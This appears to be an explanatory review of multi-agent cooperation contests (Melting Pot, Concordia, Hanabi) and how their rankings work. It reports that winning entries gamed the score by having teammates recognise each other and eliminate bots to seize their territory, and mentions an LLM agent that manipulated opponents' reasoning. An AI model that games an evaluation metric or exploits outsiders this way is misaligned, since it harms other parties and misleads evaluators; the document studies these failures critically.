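In the prisoner's dilemma, both rookie and MeltingTeam thought agents should ideally cooperate with teammates and defect against bots. MeltingTeam found it too hard to tell the two apart from images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with both. It changed the reward to 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for everything else, because steady cooperation earned more in the scenarios than steady defection. MeltingTeam might have chosen differently if its network had been better at recognising teammates.

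The Tess-v1 team found that self-play could remove aggression that they wanted to keep. In Allelopathic Harvest, they rewarded agents for planting red and for zapping players who planted other colours. After some training, everyone planted red and the agents lost the ability to zap. The team then trained four focal agents with twelve players that moved at random, to give them new targets.

By contrast, monkey_king's agents began the prisoner's dilemma by trying to cooperate. After opponents defected against them five times, they switched permanently to defecting. In Clean Up, they lined up in the first 30 steps, as Marlshmallows' agents did, and divided the jobs according to how many teammates they could count.

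### How removing a player raises the score

Trivedi and colleagues describe a Territory episode in which two focal agents removed the only bot near them and then shared the territory. Removing the bot raises the focal agents' score because they can divide its walls between them. Suppose, for example, that two focal agents and a bot hold walls worth 9 units in total. If all three share the walls equally, each earns 3. If the focal agents immediately remove the bot and divide its walls, they earn 4.5 each and the bot earns nothing.

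| Measure | Equal shares | Bot removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the focal agents | 3 | 4.5 |
| Total of all players | 9 | 9 |
| Return of the bot | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest return of any player | 3 | 0 |
| Product of the three returns | 27 | 0 |

The focal average rises by half, although the group produces no more than before. If the attack destroys territory worth L units, each focal agent earns (9 − L)/2, which is more than 3 as long as L is less than 3. The two agents would therefore gain from the attack even if it destroyed almost a third of what the group could earn.

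The attack depends on focal agents recognising each other, because an agent that attacked every player would also attack its teammate, whose return counts towards the score. With a reliable signal, focal agents can share peacefully among themselves and attack only players whose rewards don't count.

The signal also needs at least two focal agents, and it works because they all come from the same entry. If the organisers had filled the focal places with agents from several teams, Marlshmallows' agents would have treated the other teams' agents as bots, because those agents would not have given the signal. But each team's score would then have depended on which other teams took part, as in Axelrod's tournaments.

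Agents that recognize one another do not always harm others. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots start to clean if a focal agent does. One entry's focal agents lined up to identify one another, started the bots cleaning and then ate apples for the rest of the episode. Trivedi and colleagues call this coordination within the group but say it isn't necessarily antisocial. The apples grow for everyone, though the bots do the cleaning, which earns no reward.

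### What the organisers found

High focal returns often coincided with low returns for the bots. From this and from videos of the games, the organisers conclude that entries had overfitted to the contest's metric and failed to cooperate with outsiders. In some games, though, bots can earn low returns without being attacked. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, bots that prefer green berries earn less when the focal agents make red the dominant colour, even if nobody zaps them. The Territory videos are more direct evidence of attacks.

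The leading teams also ranked high because of their results in a few substrates. The top two did very well in some substrates and very badly in others. Qin and colleagues report that their team ranked first in Clean Up and did well in Territory, which made up for its failure in Allelopathic Harvest.

This can happen because the ranking uses a plain average of scores that have no upper limit. Suppose entry A scores 3.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 in the four substrates, and entry B scores 1.1 in each. B does better in three of the four and beats the best baseline in all four, but A wins the contest because its average is 1.2.

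Third, Trivedi and colleagues suspected that the secret scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had expected. They had created both from the same classes of scenario, changing details such as the number of focal agents or the mix of bots. A program written for the turn-taking and reciprocating bots in the public scenarios would therefore play with much the same kinds of partner in the final.

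The practice phase revealed more about the final test, because its 12 scenarios were among the final 51. For ten days, teams could see their practice scores and change their agents. With two submissions a day, a team could test up to 20 versions on almost a quarter of the final test. It couldn't see the bots or their code, but it could keep whichever version scored best. AIcrowd told the teams in advance that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final ones.

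The rules let teams use the public scenarios however they liked. Adjusting a program by hand after watching it play with the public bots has much the same effect as training against them. MeltingTeam tried training with the public bots, but saw little improvement and left them out of its final training.

The contest therefore tested agents with new bots of mostly familiar kinds. This was a harder test than the public scenarios, but it gives weaker evidence about how the agents would treat a kind of partner their designers had not considered.

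### Would the proposed remedies have blocked the winning method?

Trivedi and colleagues propose ranking entries by their scores in each substrate, designing more varied scenarios, and using several measures of social welfare.

Ranking entries within each substrate and averaging the four ranks would deal with the problem of entries A and B, because a huge score in Territory would count for no more than a narrow win there. Marlshmallows might then not have placed first overall. But the attack would have been no less useful, because removing bots still raises an entry's rank within Territory.

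More varied scenarios would make rules that depend on particular bots less effective, such as the thresholds for leaving the river in Clean Up. They would have less effect on agents that recognize their teammates by a signal, since these agents don't need to know anything about the other players. A bot with an entirely new strategy would still fail to give the signal, and the agents would target it.

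Some kinds of variety would make the attack riskier or less effective. In two of the four public Territory scenarios, the bots do nothing, so they pose no risk to an attacker. Bots that defend themselves well would make an attack riskier, and bots that copy what they see might be mistaken for teammates. In a scenario with a single focal agent, that agent would have no allies, although it could still attack.

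The effect of adding more welfare measures depends on which ones the organisers choose. Their own definition of social welfare, the total return of all players, is 9 in both columns of the table above, so it would not penalise the attack. They also mention Rawlsian welfare, which measures a group by its worst-off member, and Nash welfare, which usually multiplies everyone's returns together. Both fall to zero when the focal agents remove the bot.

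The organisers' main suggestion is to report the bots' average return as a secondary measure. In the example, this return drops from 3 to 0, so a reader would notice the attack. To change the ranking, the score would also have to include the bots' return with enough weight. If the score were the focal average plus w times the bots' average, sharing would score 3 + 3w and the attack 4.5, so sharing would win only if w were more than 0.5.

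Even a large weight on the bots' return would fail in some scenarios. A bot that does nothing claims few or no walls, so removing it hardly lowers its return. In other scenarios the bot is an aggressor, and a focal agent would lose points for removing it in self-defence. Bots can also earn more by exploiting a generous partner, as the baseline results showed. Organisers could have detected the winning method from the bots' return where the bots were peaceful and productive, but they would still need to watch the games or measure harm separately.

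### Capability profiles from tagged scenarios

Trivedi and colleagues used a method called a measurement layout to try to infer what each entry was good at, because an overall score can't show whether an entry won through cooperation or something else.

People tag each scenario with the demands it makes, such as having to adapt as a visitor or defend against attack. The model gives an entry an unknown ability for each demand. It converts the difference between the ability and the demand into a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the ability exceeds the demand. Multiplying these numbers, together with a noise term, gives the expected score, so a strength in one area can't fully make up for a weakness in another. The software then finds the abilities that best fit the entry's scores.

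The organisers wrote 16 tags but used only four in these profiles: resident, visitor, defence and flexibility. They added the four substrates as further demands. In its profile, the winning entry was strong as a visitor and in defence and flexibility, but among the worst in the prisoner's dilemma. A low-ranked entry was the best at Allelopathic Harvest among the eight profiled. Someone trying to improve either entry would learn more from its profile than from its rank.

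The organisers checked the profiles by predicting scores they had kept out of the fitting. They compared three methods on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prediction method | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| The entry's plain average | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| Capability profile | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost, a predictor that gives no profile | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The profiles predicted better than the plain average, so the tags carry some information about which scenarios an entry will do poorly on. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did better still but doesn't explain its predictions in terms of abilities. It also learned from more data, using all 408 cases from the eight entries, while each profile used only the 51 cases from its own entry, one per scenario. The difference in error therefore doesn't show how much accuracy the profile loses by being easy to interpret.

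One figure behind the table is probably a misprint. Trivedi and colleagues report an error of 0.120 for the plain average on an entry by team 11, which would make the mean over the eight entries 0.055 instead of the published 0.042. An error of 0.012 would fit the published mean. If 0.012 is correct, the profile predicted no better than the plain average for two of the eight entries.

Each entry has only 51 cases from which to estimate eight abilities, so the estimates are also fragile, especially when a tag applies to only a handful of scenarios. The organisers fitted each profile on 90% of the cases and tested it on the other 10%, or about five scenarios. They repeated this three times and averaged the results.

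### A second analysis focused on cooperation

*Beyond the high score* applies the method to 26 entries from twelve teams and reduces the 16 tags to seven. It drops three tags that exactly duplicated others. For example, "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" applied to the same scenarios, so no analysis of these scores could separate them. It drops six more because entries did not score lower on scenarios with those tags, although each tag was meant to mark something that makes a scenario harder. The remaining seven are prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

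In this version, each demand j is either present or absent in a scenario. An entry has an ability θⱼ for each demand and a base chance ρ, which applies whenever a demand is absent:

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ is θⱼ if demand j is present and ρ if it is absent

The best entry from team 1, the contest winner, has an estimated base chance of 0.837 and an estimated reciprocity ability of 0.416. Its expected score is 0.837⁷, or 0.29, in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and 0.837⁶ × 0.416, or 0.14, if reciprocity is the only demand. Its visitor ability is 0.974, so its expected score is 0.33 in a scenario with only that demand.

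The low value for reciprocity fits the winner's code, which favored defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Three of the six public scenarios contained bots that stop cooperating for good after one or more defections. But the model leaves out the substrates, so the low value could instead reflect poor performance in one game for a reason other than poor reciprocity.

Higher-ranked entries tended to have a higher base chance, meaning they did better where the seven demands were absent. Some lower-ranked entries had higher estimated abilities for reciprocity, convention following and welcoming newcomers. *Beyond the high score* suggests that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. This pattern fits what is known of the winning code, but general skill, such as finding apples quickly, would also raise the base chance.

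This analysis used more data per entry, but not more scenarios. It divided each scenario's 80 episodes into 16 blocks of five, which gave 816 scores, and put 653 of them in the training set. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had scores in both the training and test sets. At least some of the predictions were therefore for new episodes of scenarios in the training set, which is easier than predicting scores in a new scenario.

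Some ability estimates are very uncertain. One of team 9's entries has an estimated ability of 0.592 with prosocial newcomers, but the model's 94% range runs from 0.295 to 0.912. *Beyond the high score* recommends that future contests avoid duplicate tags and include more scenarios for each demand.

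## The 2024 Concordia contest for language-model agents

Entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest could build their agents however they liked, so the results mixed differences in design with differences in training. In 2024, many of the same organisers ran a contest for language-model agents in which every entry used the same model and teams submitted only the code around it. NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* presents the event as building on the Melting Pot contest, again with new co-players in held-out scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results.

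### A world run in text

Concordia is an open-source library from Google DeepMind for simulations in plain language. An agent reads a description of its surroundings and writes what it will say or try to do. A program called the game master uses a language model to decide what happens as a result, then sends each agent a description of what it can observe. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) compare this to tabletop role-playing games, where the game master supplies every part of the story except the players' own choices.

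The contest kept Melting Pot's division between a substrate and the bots in it, and its resident and visitor modes. But each team submitted one agent for all the substrates, while Melting Pot teams had submitted a separate population for each. The software gave every agent a character with its own memories, personality and social position. Entrants didn't know in advance which characters, settings or co-players their agent would get. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls.

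Text lets agents make promises, argue and bargain, which Melting Pot agents can't do, but it also makes the test less exact. Melting Pot's software counts apples. In Concordia, a language model interprets the agents' actions, and a scoring component, also based on a language model, turns the outcomes into numbers. Either can misinterpret what happened, and an agent's choice of words may affect its score.

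### One model for every entry

Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

π(o) = LLM(f(o))

Here o is what the agent has observed, f is the entrant's code and LLM is the language model. The code, often called scaffolding, can store memories, do calculations and choose what to ask the model. The organisers limited the number of model calls per step and the length of the text. They chose Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, because it performed best for its cost among the models they tried.

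All teams use the same model, so a team can't win by paying for a better one, and a difference between two entries can't come from the models' pretraining. This removes one of the largest differences among the agents tested on Melting Pot.

The disadvantage is that the result applies only to scaffolding on Gemma 2 9B. Code that lists every promise made so far may help a model that forgets them but not one that remembers them, so the best scaffolding for a weak model could be a poor choice for a strong one. The contest also can't show how language-model agents compare with agents trained by reinforcement learning, because it isn't open to both.

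Some inequality remained. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey after the contest, 14 said limited computing resources had held them back. Teams that rated their programming skills highly tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.81 between skill and final rank (negative because the best rank is 1). For machine-learning skill, the correlation was only −0.10. These are self-ratings from a small group, but they suggest that careful software work mattered more than knowledge of learning algorithms.

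### Five substrates with room for mutual gain

| Substrate | What happens | Skills the organisers tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose, in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Friends try to meet at the same pub, though they prefer different ones and a pub may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
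| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike or work | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own villagers' support | Negotiation, persuasion |

Smith and colleagues wanted "cooperation-eliciting" scenarios, in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. To design them, they divided the possible strategies in each substrate into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, then wrote bots based on common human patterns, such as the naive altruist, the stubborn player and the conditional cooperator.

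Measuring social welfare requires comparing one player's gain with another's loss, and there is no agreed way to do this. Because the cooperative choices are known, the protocol can instead score a focal agent by the share of players in the scenario who choose the cooperative strategy.

The contest itself seems to have used a different measure. Smith and colleagues say in their appendix that the scores came from individual returns, which could count as cooperation scores because agents needed to cooperate skilfully to do well. The two measures give the same ranking only if the scenarios reward cooperation.

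### Labor Collective Action in both modes

In Labor Collective Action, a boss has cut wages. If enough workers strike, the boss raises wages again for everyone, but a striker earns nothing that day. There is also a labour organiser, and the workers can talk to one another between decisions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five workers, four days and a wage of 2 a day. If at least four workers strike on the first day, the boss pays 5 a day for the remaining three days. Otherwise the strike collapses and the wage stays at 2. If the strike succeeds, each striker earns 15 over the four days and anyone who kept working earns 17. If it fails, strikers earn 6 and the others earn 8.

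In visitor mode, one focal agent joins four bots. What it should do depends on them.

| The four bots | Focal agent strikes | Focal agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Three strike, one works | 15 | 8 |
| Two strike, one works, one strikes if persuaded | 15 if it persuades that bot, 6 if not | 8 |
| All four strike | 15 | 17 |
| None strikes | 6 | 8 |

In the first row, the focal agent's strike decides the outcome, so its own interest matches the group's. In the second row, the agent also needs to persuade the undecided bot. If it strikes without persuading the bot, it does worse than if it had ignored the strike.

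The third row fails the organisers' condition because the strike succeeds without the focal agent, which earns more by working. It gets a return of 17 if it free-rides and 15 if it strikes. Scoring by the share of cooperators would favour striking, since all five workers then cooperate instead of four. A social dilemma in the substrate therefore doesn't guarantee that a scenario rewards cooperation. The designers also have to match the bots to the payoffs.

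In the fourth row, agents have no opportunity to cooperate. Smith and colleagues included some uncooperative groups of bots in the final test to see whether agents would notice and avoid wasting effort.

In resident mode, four focal agents might join one bot that never strikes. Their strike can still succeed, but only if all four take part, and the bot keeps earning while they do. If one of them copies the bot, the strike fails and the other three are left with 6 each. The scenario tests whether a majority keeps cooperating when it can see a free rider.

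Limiting a test to mutual gains ties the score more closely to cooperation. In the Melting Pot contest, the winning agents gained by removing bots and taking their territory, and a scenario that rewarded this would not meet Smith and colleagues' condition. But when agents can never gain from exploitation, the test can't distinguish a reliable cooperator from an agent that would exploit its partners whenever that benefited it. A high score shows that an agent can find and use a chance for mutual gain, but not how it would treat others in the case described in the table's third row.

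Some entrants did plan for conflict. One team described an agent that manipulated its opponents' reasoning by repeating their statements in altered form. Another agent, Secret AIgent, tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, much as the Melting Pot winner recognised its teammates by a signal. It finished 20th of 26, so the approach had no obvious advantage, though a single entry is weak evidence.

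### What the entries scored

The contest had 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The organisers tested the final agents in 14 held-out scenarios and rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Unlike the Melting Pot scale, this scale doesn't change when a new agent is added to the table.

The average score was 0.426. In a few scenarios the agents averaged more than half of the maximum, and in one they came close to 0.9. However, a score of 1 may not be achievable in every scenario. In the strike example, individual totals range from 6 to 17, but a focal agent among four bots that never strike can total at most 8, which is 0.18 on that scale. If the organisers calculated their limits from the rules without allowing for the bots, 0.426 understates how well the agents played.

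Comparing entries with another agent avoids this problem. The organisers supplied a ready-made baseline called rational_agent. Smith and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences in scenario difficulty, and found that only five entries did clearly better than this baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary, *Concordia Contest*, reports 15 entries above the best baseline. The two figures are compatible because 15 entries rank above rational_agent in the main table, but for ten of them the lead was too small to rule out chance. The remaining ten entries ranked below rational_agent, so their teams' additions may have made the agent worse.

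Agents scored lower in scenarios tagged with persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these tags lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues inferred ability profiles, as Trivedi and colleagues had done for Melting Pot, and found that the leading entries differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

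They take the negative effects as a sign that the test measures cooperation. But the tags overlap heavily with the substrates. Convention following appears only in Reality Show and coordination only in Pub Coordination, so low scores there could come from anything else that makes those two substrates hard. Persuasion applies to every substrate except Haggling, so its effect is partly a comparison between Haggling and the rest.

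The transcripts show more basic failures, in which agents lost track of their goals or said one thing and did another. In one Haggling episode, a merchant says she paid two coins for each apple, offers to sell them for one and a half, and then lowers her price to one and a quarter. If she was telling the truth, she would lose money at either price. Smith and colleagues used a language model to describe the agents' behaviour, and it produced a description that credited her with flexibility and "cooperative intent", which is a reason to treat such descriptions with caution.

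### How scenario scores become a ranking

The simplest way to rank agents is to average their scores, but the result depends on which scenarios the designers include. Suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 in three scenarios, and agent B scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. B leads 0.47 to 0.43. If the designers add a near-copy of the first scenario, A leads 0.55 to 0.45.

The problem can be hard to spot. Each agent scores the same in the second and third scenarios, so those two might already be near-copies. Dropping one also puts A ahead by 0.55 to 0.45. The Concordia contest drew 14 scenarios from five substrates, so a plain average would give the most weight to the substrate with the most scenarios.

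*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, a method that ignores redundant tests. It treats evaluation as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mix of agents to get the highest score, and the other chooses a mix of tests to keep that score low. Each agent's rating is its average score on the mix of tests at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its mix.

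In the example, the equilibrium gives the first scenario a weight of 0.375 and the other two a total of 0.625. A and B then both score 0.4625. If the designers duplicate the first scenario, its two copies share the 0.375 and the agents remain tied.

When Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs. They also cautioned that the method takes control away from the evaluator and can only detect differences between tests that show up in the scores of the agents supplied.

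*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found that these drawbacks matter in practice. With eight Atari agents, Nash averaging gave all the weight to four of the 54 games and put four agents in joint first place. Adding results for a human and a random player changed three of the four games that received weight. Lanctot and colleagues also object to the goal itself, because if repeating a test can never affect the result, an evaluator can't give more weight to a test that matters more.

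They suggest treating each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the order within a scenario counts, so nobody has to compare points in Haggling with points in Reality Show. This reduces the influence of huge scores, but duplicate scenarios can still change the result. B beats A in two of the original three scenarios. If one copy of the first scenario is added, they tie at two each, and if a second is added, A wins.

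Smith and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess, for the main ranking and checked them with voting methods. Elo predicts that agent i will beat agent j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The ratings rise and fall until the predictions fit the record of wins and losses as well as possible.

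A single number per agent can't represent a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose agents X, Y and Z take part in nine scenarios. Four of them rank the agents X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and three rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y 7 to 2, Y beats Z 6 to 3, and Z beats X 5 to 4.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Fits one rating per agent to all the wins and losses | X first (11 wins), Y and Z tied (8 each) |
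| Copeland | Gives a point for each rival that an agent beats in most scenarios, half a point for a tie | All tied with 1 point |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | X, Y, Z |
| Maximal lotteries | Finds a random mix of agents that no rival beats on average | Z 5/9, X 3/9, Y 1/9 |

The last method gives Z the largest share because Z is the only agent that beats X. Lanctot and colleagues use an iterative version that removes the agents in the winning mix and repeats the calculation with the rest. If one agent beats every other, it makes up the whole winning mix in the first round. *Deviation Ratings* describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, extended from votes to other kinds of payoff, so the two approaches are closely related despite the disagreement about duplicated tests.

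 *Deviation Ratings* (2025) adds that some extensions of Nash averaging to games with more players lose the guarantee against duplicates.

No method is best for every purpose, but Lanctot and colleagues tested how well several of them predict new results. They used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and betrayal, and predicted the order of the players in held-out games. Copeland's method had the lowest error, significantly lower than Elo's. Borda, another voting method, did worse than Elo.

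### How far the contest ranking held

In the first stage of the test, all the entries played with the organisers' bots. In the second stage, which decided the winner, the leaders also played with one another. Smith and colleagues say in some places that five agents reached the second stage and in others that six did. The six agents listed in the results include the rational_agent baseline, so five submissions reached the second stage. This matches the three winners and two honourable mentions that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced.

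The table shows where the leading entries ranked under different methods. An equals sign marks a tie. The fourth column of ranks uses maximal lotteries but counts each run of a scenario as a separate vote.

| Entry | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Each run as a vote | Final, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4= | 4 |
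| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 13 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 9 | not in the final |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 16= | 5 |

Much the same entries stayed near the top and the baseline stayed in the lower half, although the order among the leaders changed. Smith and colleagues write that the same top three emerged under every method, but this is true only of the final. The differences in the first stage were small. Megamind's lead of 24 Elo points over taehun_cgcal, for example, meant a 53% chance of beating it.

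These small differences decided who reached the final. The contest winner, taehun_cgcal, would have missed the final if the organisers had counted each run as a vote. Taehun Cha designed the agent to look for common ground among the other agents while considering its own expected profit.

The published ranked-pairs results, which put taehun_cgcal eighth, are doubtful. Megamind scores 25 out of 25 under Copeland's method, so it won a majority of its comparisons with each other agent. Ranked pairs must put such an agent alone in first place, but the published table has Megamind tied with super_agent. The table's scores also add up to 325, the total that Copeland's method produces for 26 agents. The table probably contains Copeland scores from a different set of votes.

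In the final, all the methods gave the same first three places but differed on Megamind, which had led when playing with the organisers' bots. Elo placed it last, below the baseline, while the voting methods placed it fourth. This would happen if Megamind narrowly beat super_agent and the baseline but lost heavily to the top three.

Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter whoever it was facing. This approach may have worked better against the bots than against other entrants' agents, but no experiment tested this. As in Axelrod's tournaments, a different fifth finalist could also have changed the order of the other four.

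### Overfitting and a weak model

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, in which case the low final scores don't show a basic limit on language models' ability to cooperate. Teams could test a new version every day for two months, so they had many chances to fit their code to the public bots.

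Overfitting is one possible explanation, but the final scenarios may also have been harder, because they included uncooperative bots, whereas the development phase had only cooperative groups. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which made earlier scores a poor guide. Running a few unchanged baseline agents in both sets of scenarios would help separate these causes. If the baselines' scores fell as much as the entries' did, the scenarios were harder, but overfitting would be the better explanation if only the entries' scores fell.

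The choice of model raises a larger doubt, because Gemma 2 9B sometimes produced no meaningful output at all. An agent that promised to strike and then went to work might have been deceiving the others or might have lost track of its promise, and the score is the same in either case. The average of 0.426 is therefore weak evidence of how stronger models would perform, and it doesn't show whether the agents lacked social skill or generally had trouble following a long conversation.

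Smith and colleagues have released the contest version of Concordia and the entrants' code, so others can run the same agents on a newer model. For a clean comparison, only the focal agents' model should change, because the game master also uses a language model and replacing that could change the simulated world. Such a test would show whether taehun_cgcal's approach still beats the baseline with a more capable underlying model. However, the 14 scenarios are now public and a newer model's training data may include them, so a new held-out test would need new scenarios.

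## Hanabi and test partners modelled on human players

The bots in the Concordia contest followed behaviour patterns chosen by its organisers. An agent meant to work with people also needs to be tested with partners that behave like people, but trials with human players are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaces human players of the card game Hanabi with human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human games. Researchers had earlier done the same for the cooking game Overcooked.

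### Why self-play produces private codes

In Hanabi, two to five players share one score, and each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens and regains one by discarding or by completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card that doesn't fit. The score is the number of cards in the stacks, at most 25, but a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

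In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card, it can probably be played now, and even beginners will often play it without knowing its rank. Experienced players also use the finesse, in which a hint about one card prompts a player to play a different card.

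Agents trained by self-play also give hints extra meanings, but an unfamiliar partner cannot guess them. Bard and colleagues trained many agents with the same learning method. One used a colour hint to mean that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to show which card the partner should play. The ten best two-player agents each scored 20 or more with a copy of themselves. Their scores fell sharply when they played with one another, and some scored almost nothing with every other agent.

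A much smaller game, Cat & Dog, shows why this happens. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used it to test language models. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself.

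Two agents that train together can settle on "on means cat" or "on means dog", and either code earns them the full 10. If strangers are equally likely to have learned either code, half the pairs earn 10 and half lose 10, for an average of zero, whereas removing the wall guarantees 5. Self-play rewards using a code, even though removing the wall is the better choice with a stranger. In one game between two language models, Gemini 3 Pro chose cat as the natural meaning of "on", and GPT-5.2 chose dog.

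### The 2019 proposal for a pool of teammates

Bard and colleagues proposed scoring agents with a held-out pool of teammates that play in varied ways. In each trial, the agent first receives records of ten warm-up games that the teammates played among themselves. It then takes one teammate's place for a single game, in a random seat, and the testers clear its memory before the next trial. Each team from the pool needs at least 1,000 trials, with at least 100 different sets of warm-up games. In games for three or more, copies of one pool agent fill all the other seats, so that misunderstandings between different pool agents don't lower the tested agent's score.

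The warm-up games make this a test of learning from examples. An agent that has watched ten games could notice that colour hints in this team mean "discard" and play accordingly. Without the warm-up games, it would have to work out this convention during the scored game. Researchers should also report how well the pool's teams score on their own, which shows what a perfect replacement could achieve, and how well the pool's agents play with one another, which shows how varied the pool is.

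Bard and colleagues expected others to release standard pools of agents, some for training and some for testing, so that results would be comparable, but they did not supply a pool. For their demonstration they used agents they had trained, none of which could make use of warm-up games. They also tried to include SmartBot, a strong hand-written program that assumes every teammate follows the same rules it does. SmartBot crashed when a learned agent made a move that those rules exclude, and with simple fixes the pair scored zero.

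The scoring rule for lost games also needs to be standard. A 2018 competition let teams that lost all their lives keep the points they had collected. A team that failed after playing 15 cards would score 15 under that rule and zero under the one Bard and colleagues used. They found that the difference is considerable with unfamiliar teammates, who misread one another more often.

### From human games to proxies

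Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a large set of written agreements about what hints mean. The researchers used these games to build four proxies for human players, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game.

They began with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's next action from everything that player has seen so far. The clones were fragile because a mistake can lead to a position that rarely or never occurs in the records. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones averaged about 19 points, but the three-player clones averaged only 5 to 7 and scored zero in about 70% of their games.

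The researchers then improved each clone by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original. Training minimised

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D

Here L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the agent plays better, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proxy's choices differ from the clone's:

D = Σₐ c(a) × ln[c(a) / q(a)]

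where c(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the clone and the proxy give to action a. If the clone would hint 80% of the time and discard 20% of the time, a proxy with the same probabilities gets a penalty of 0, and one that reverses them gets 0.83.

With λ between 0.1 and 0.3, the finished proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points in two-player self-play and 20.9 and 21.2 with three players. They scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. The penalty was essential, since an agent trained without it in a separate experiment also scored highly in self-play but predicted only 33% of human actions, compared with 67% for the clone it had started from. The agent and the clone also played badly together.

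### How the researchers checked the likeness

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the proxies with human games that they had kept out of training, and measured two features of playing style.

| Measure | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Human actions that the proxy ranks first | 63% | 43–44% |
| Human actions among the proxy's top two (top three with three players) | 82% | 71–73% |
| Known share of a played card's colour and rank, human games | 0.44 | 0.42 |
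| The same share, proxies | 0.43–0.44 | 0.44 |
| Share of turns used for a hint when one is available, human games | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| The same share, proxies | 0.45–0.48 | 0.46–0.47 |

A first-choice match of 63% is better than it looks, because several sensible moves are often available and people would differ in which they chose. The two measures of style are weaker evidence, because very different styles can have the same average. On the first measure, a player who always knows exactly one of a card's two attributes scores 0.5, and so does a player who knows both attributes of half the cards and nothing about the rest.

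The proxies also played well with the clones in most games, but the other games failed completely. This is expected, since each proxy started as a clone and the penalty kept it similar to one.

The researchers went through one game move by move and found that the proxies followed the H-Group conventions in 88% of their moves. They describe the errors as typically human, but one proxy ignored a hint to play its blue 3 for three turns in a row. Without a count of how often people make the same errors, one game isn't enough to tell whether these are human mistakes.

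### What entrants receive

Entrants get 3,079 human games (1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player), about 2% of the total. Dizdarević and colleagues kept the number small to encourage methods that can learn from little human data. These games replace the ten warm-up games in the 2019 proposal. Entrants can study games by the kind of players the test partners imitate, but their agents cannot observe the test partners themselves before the test.

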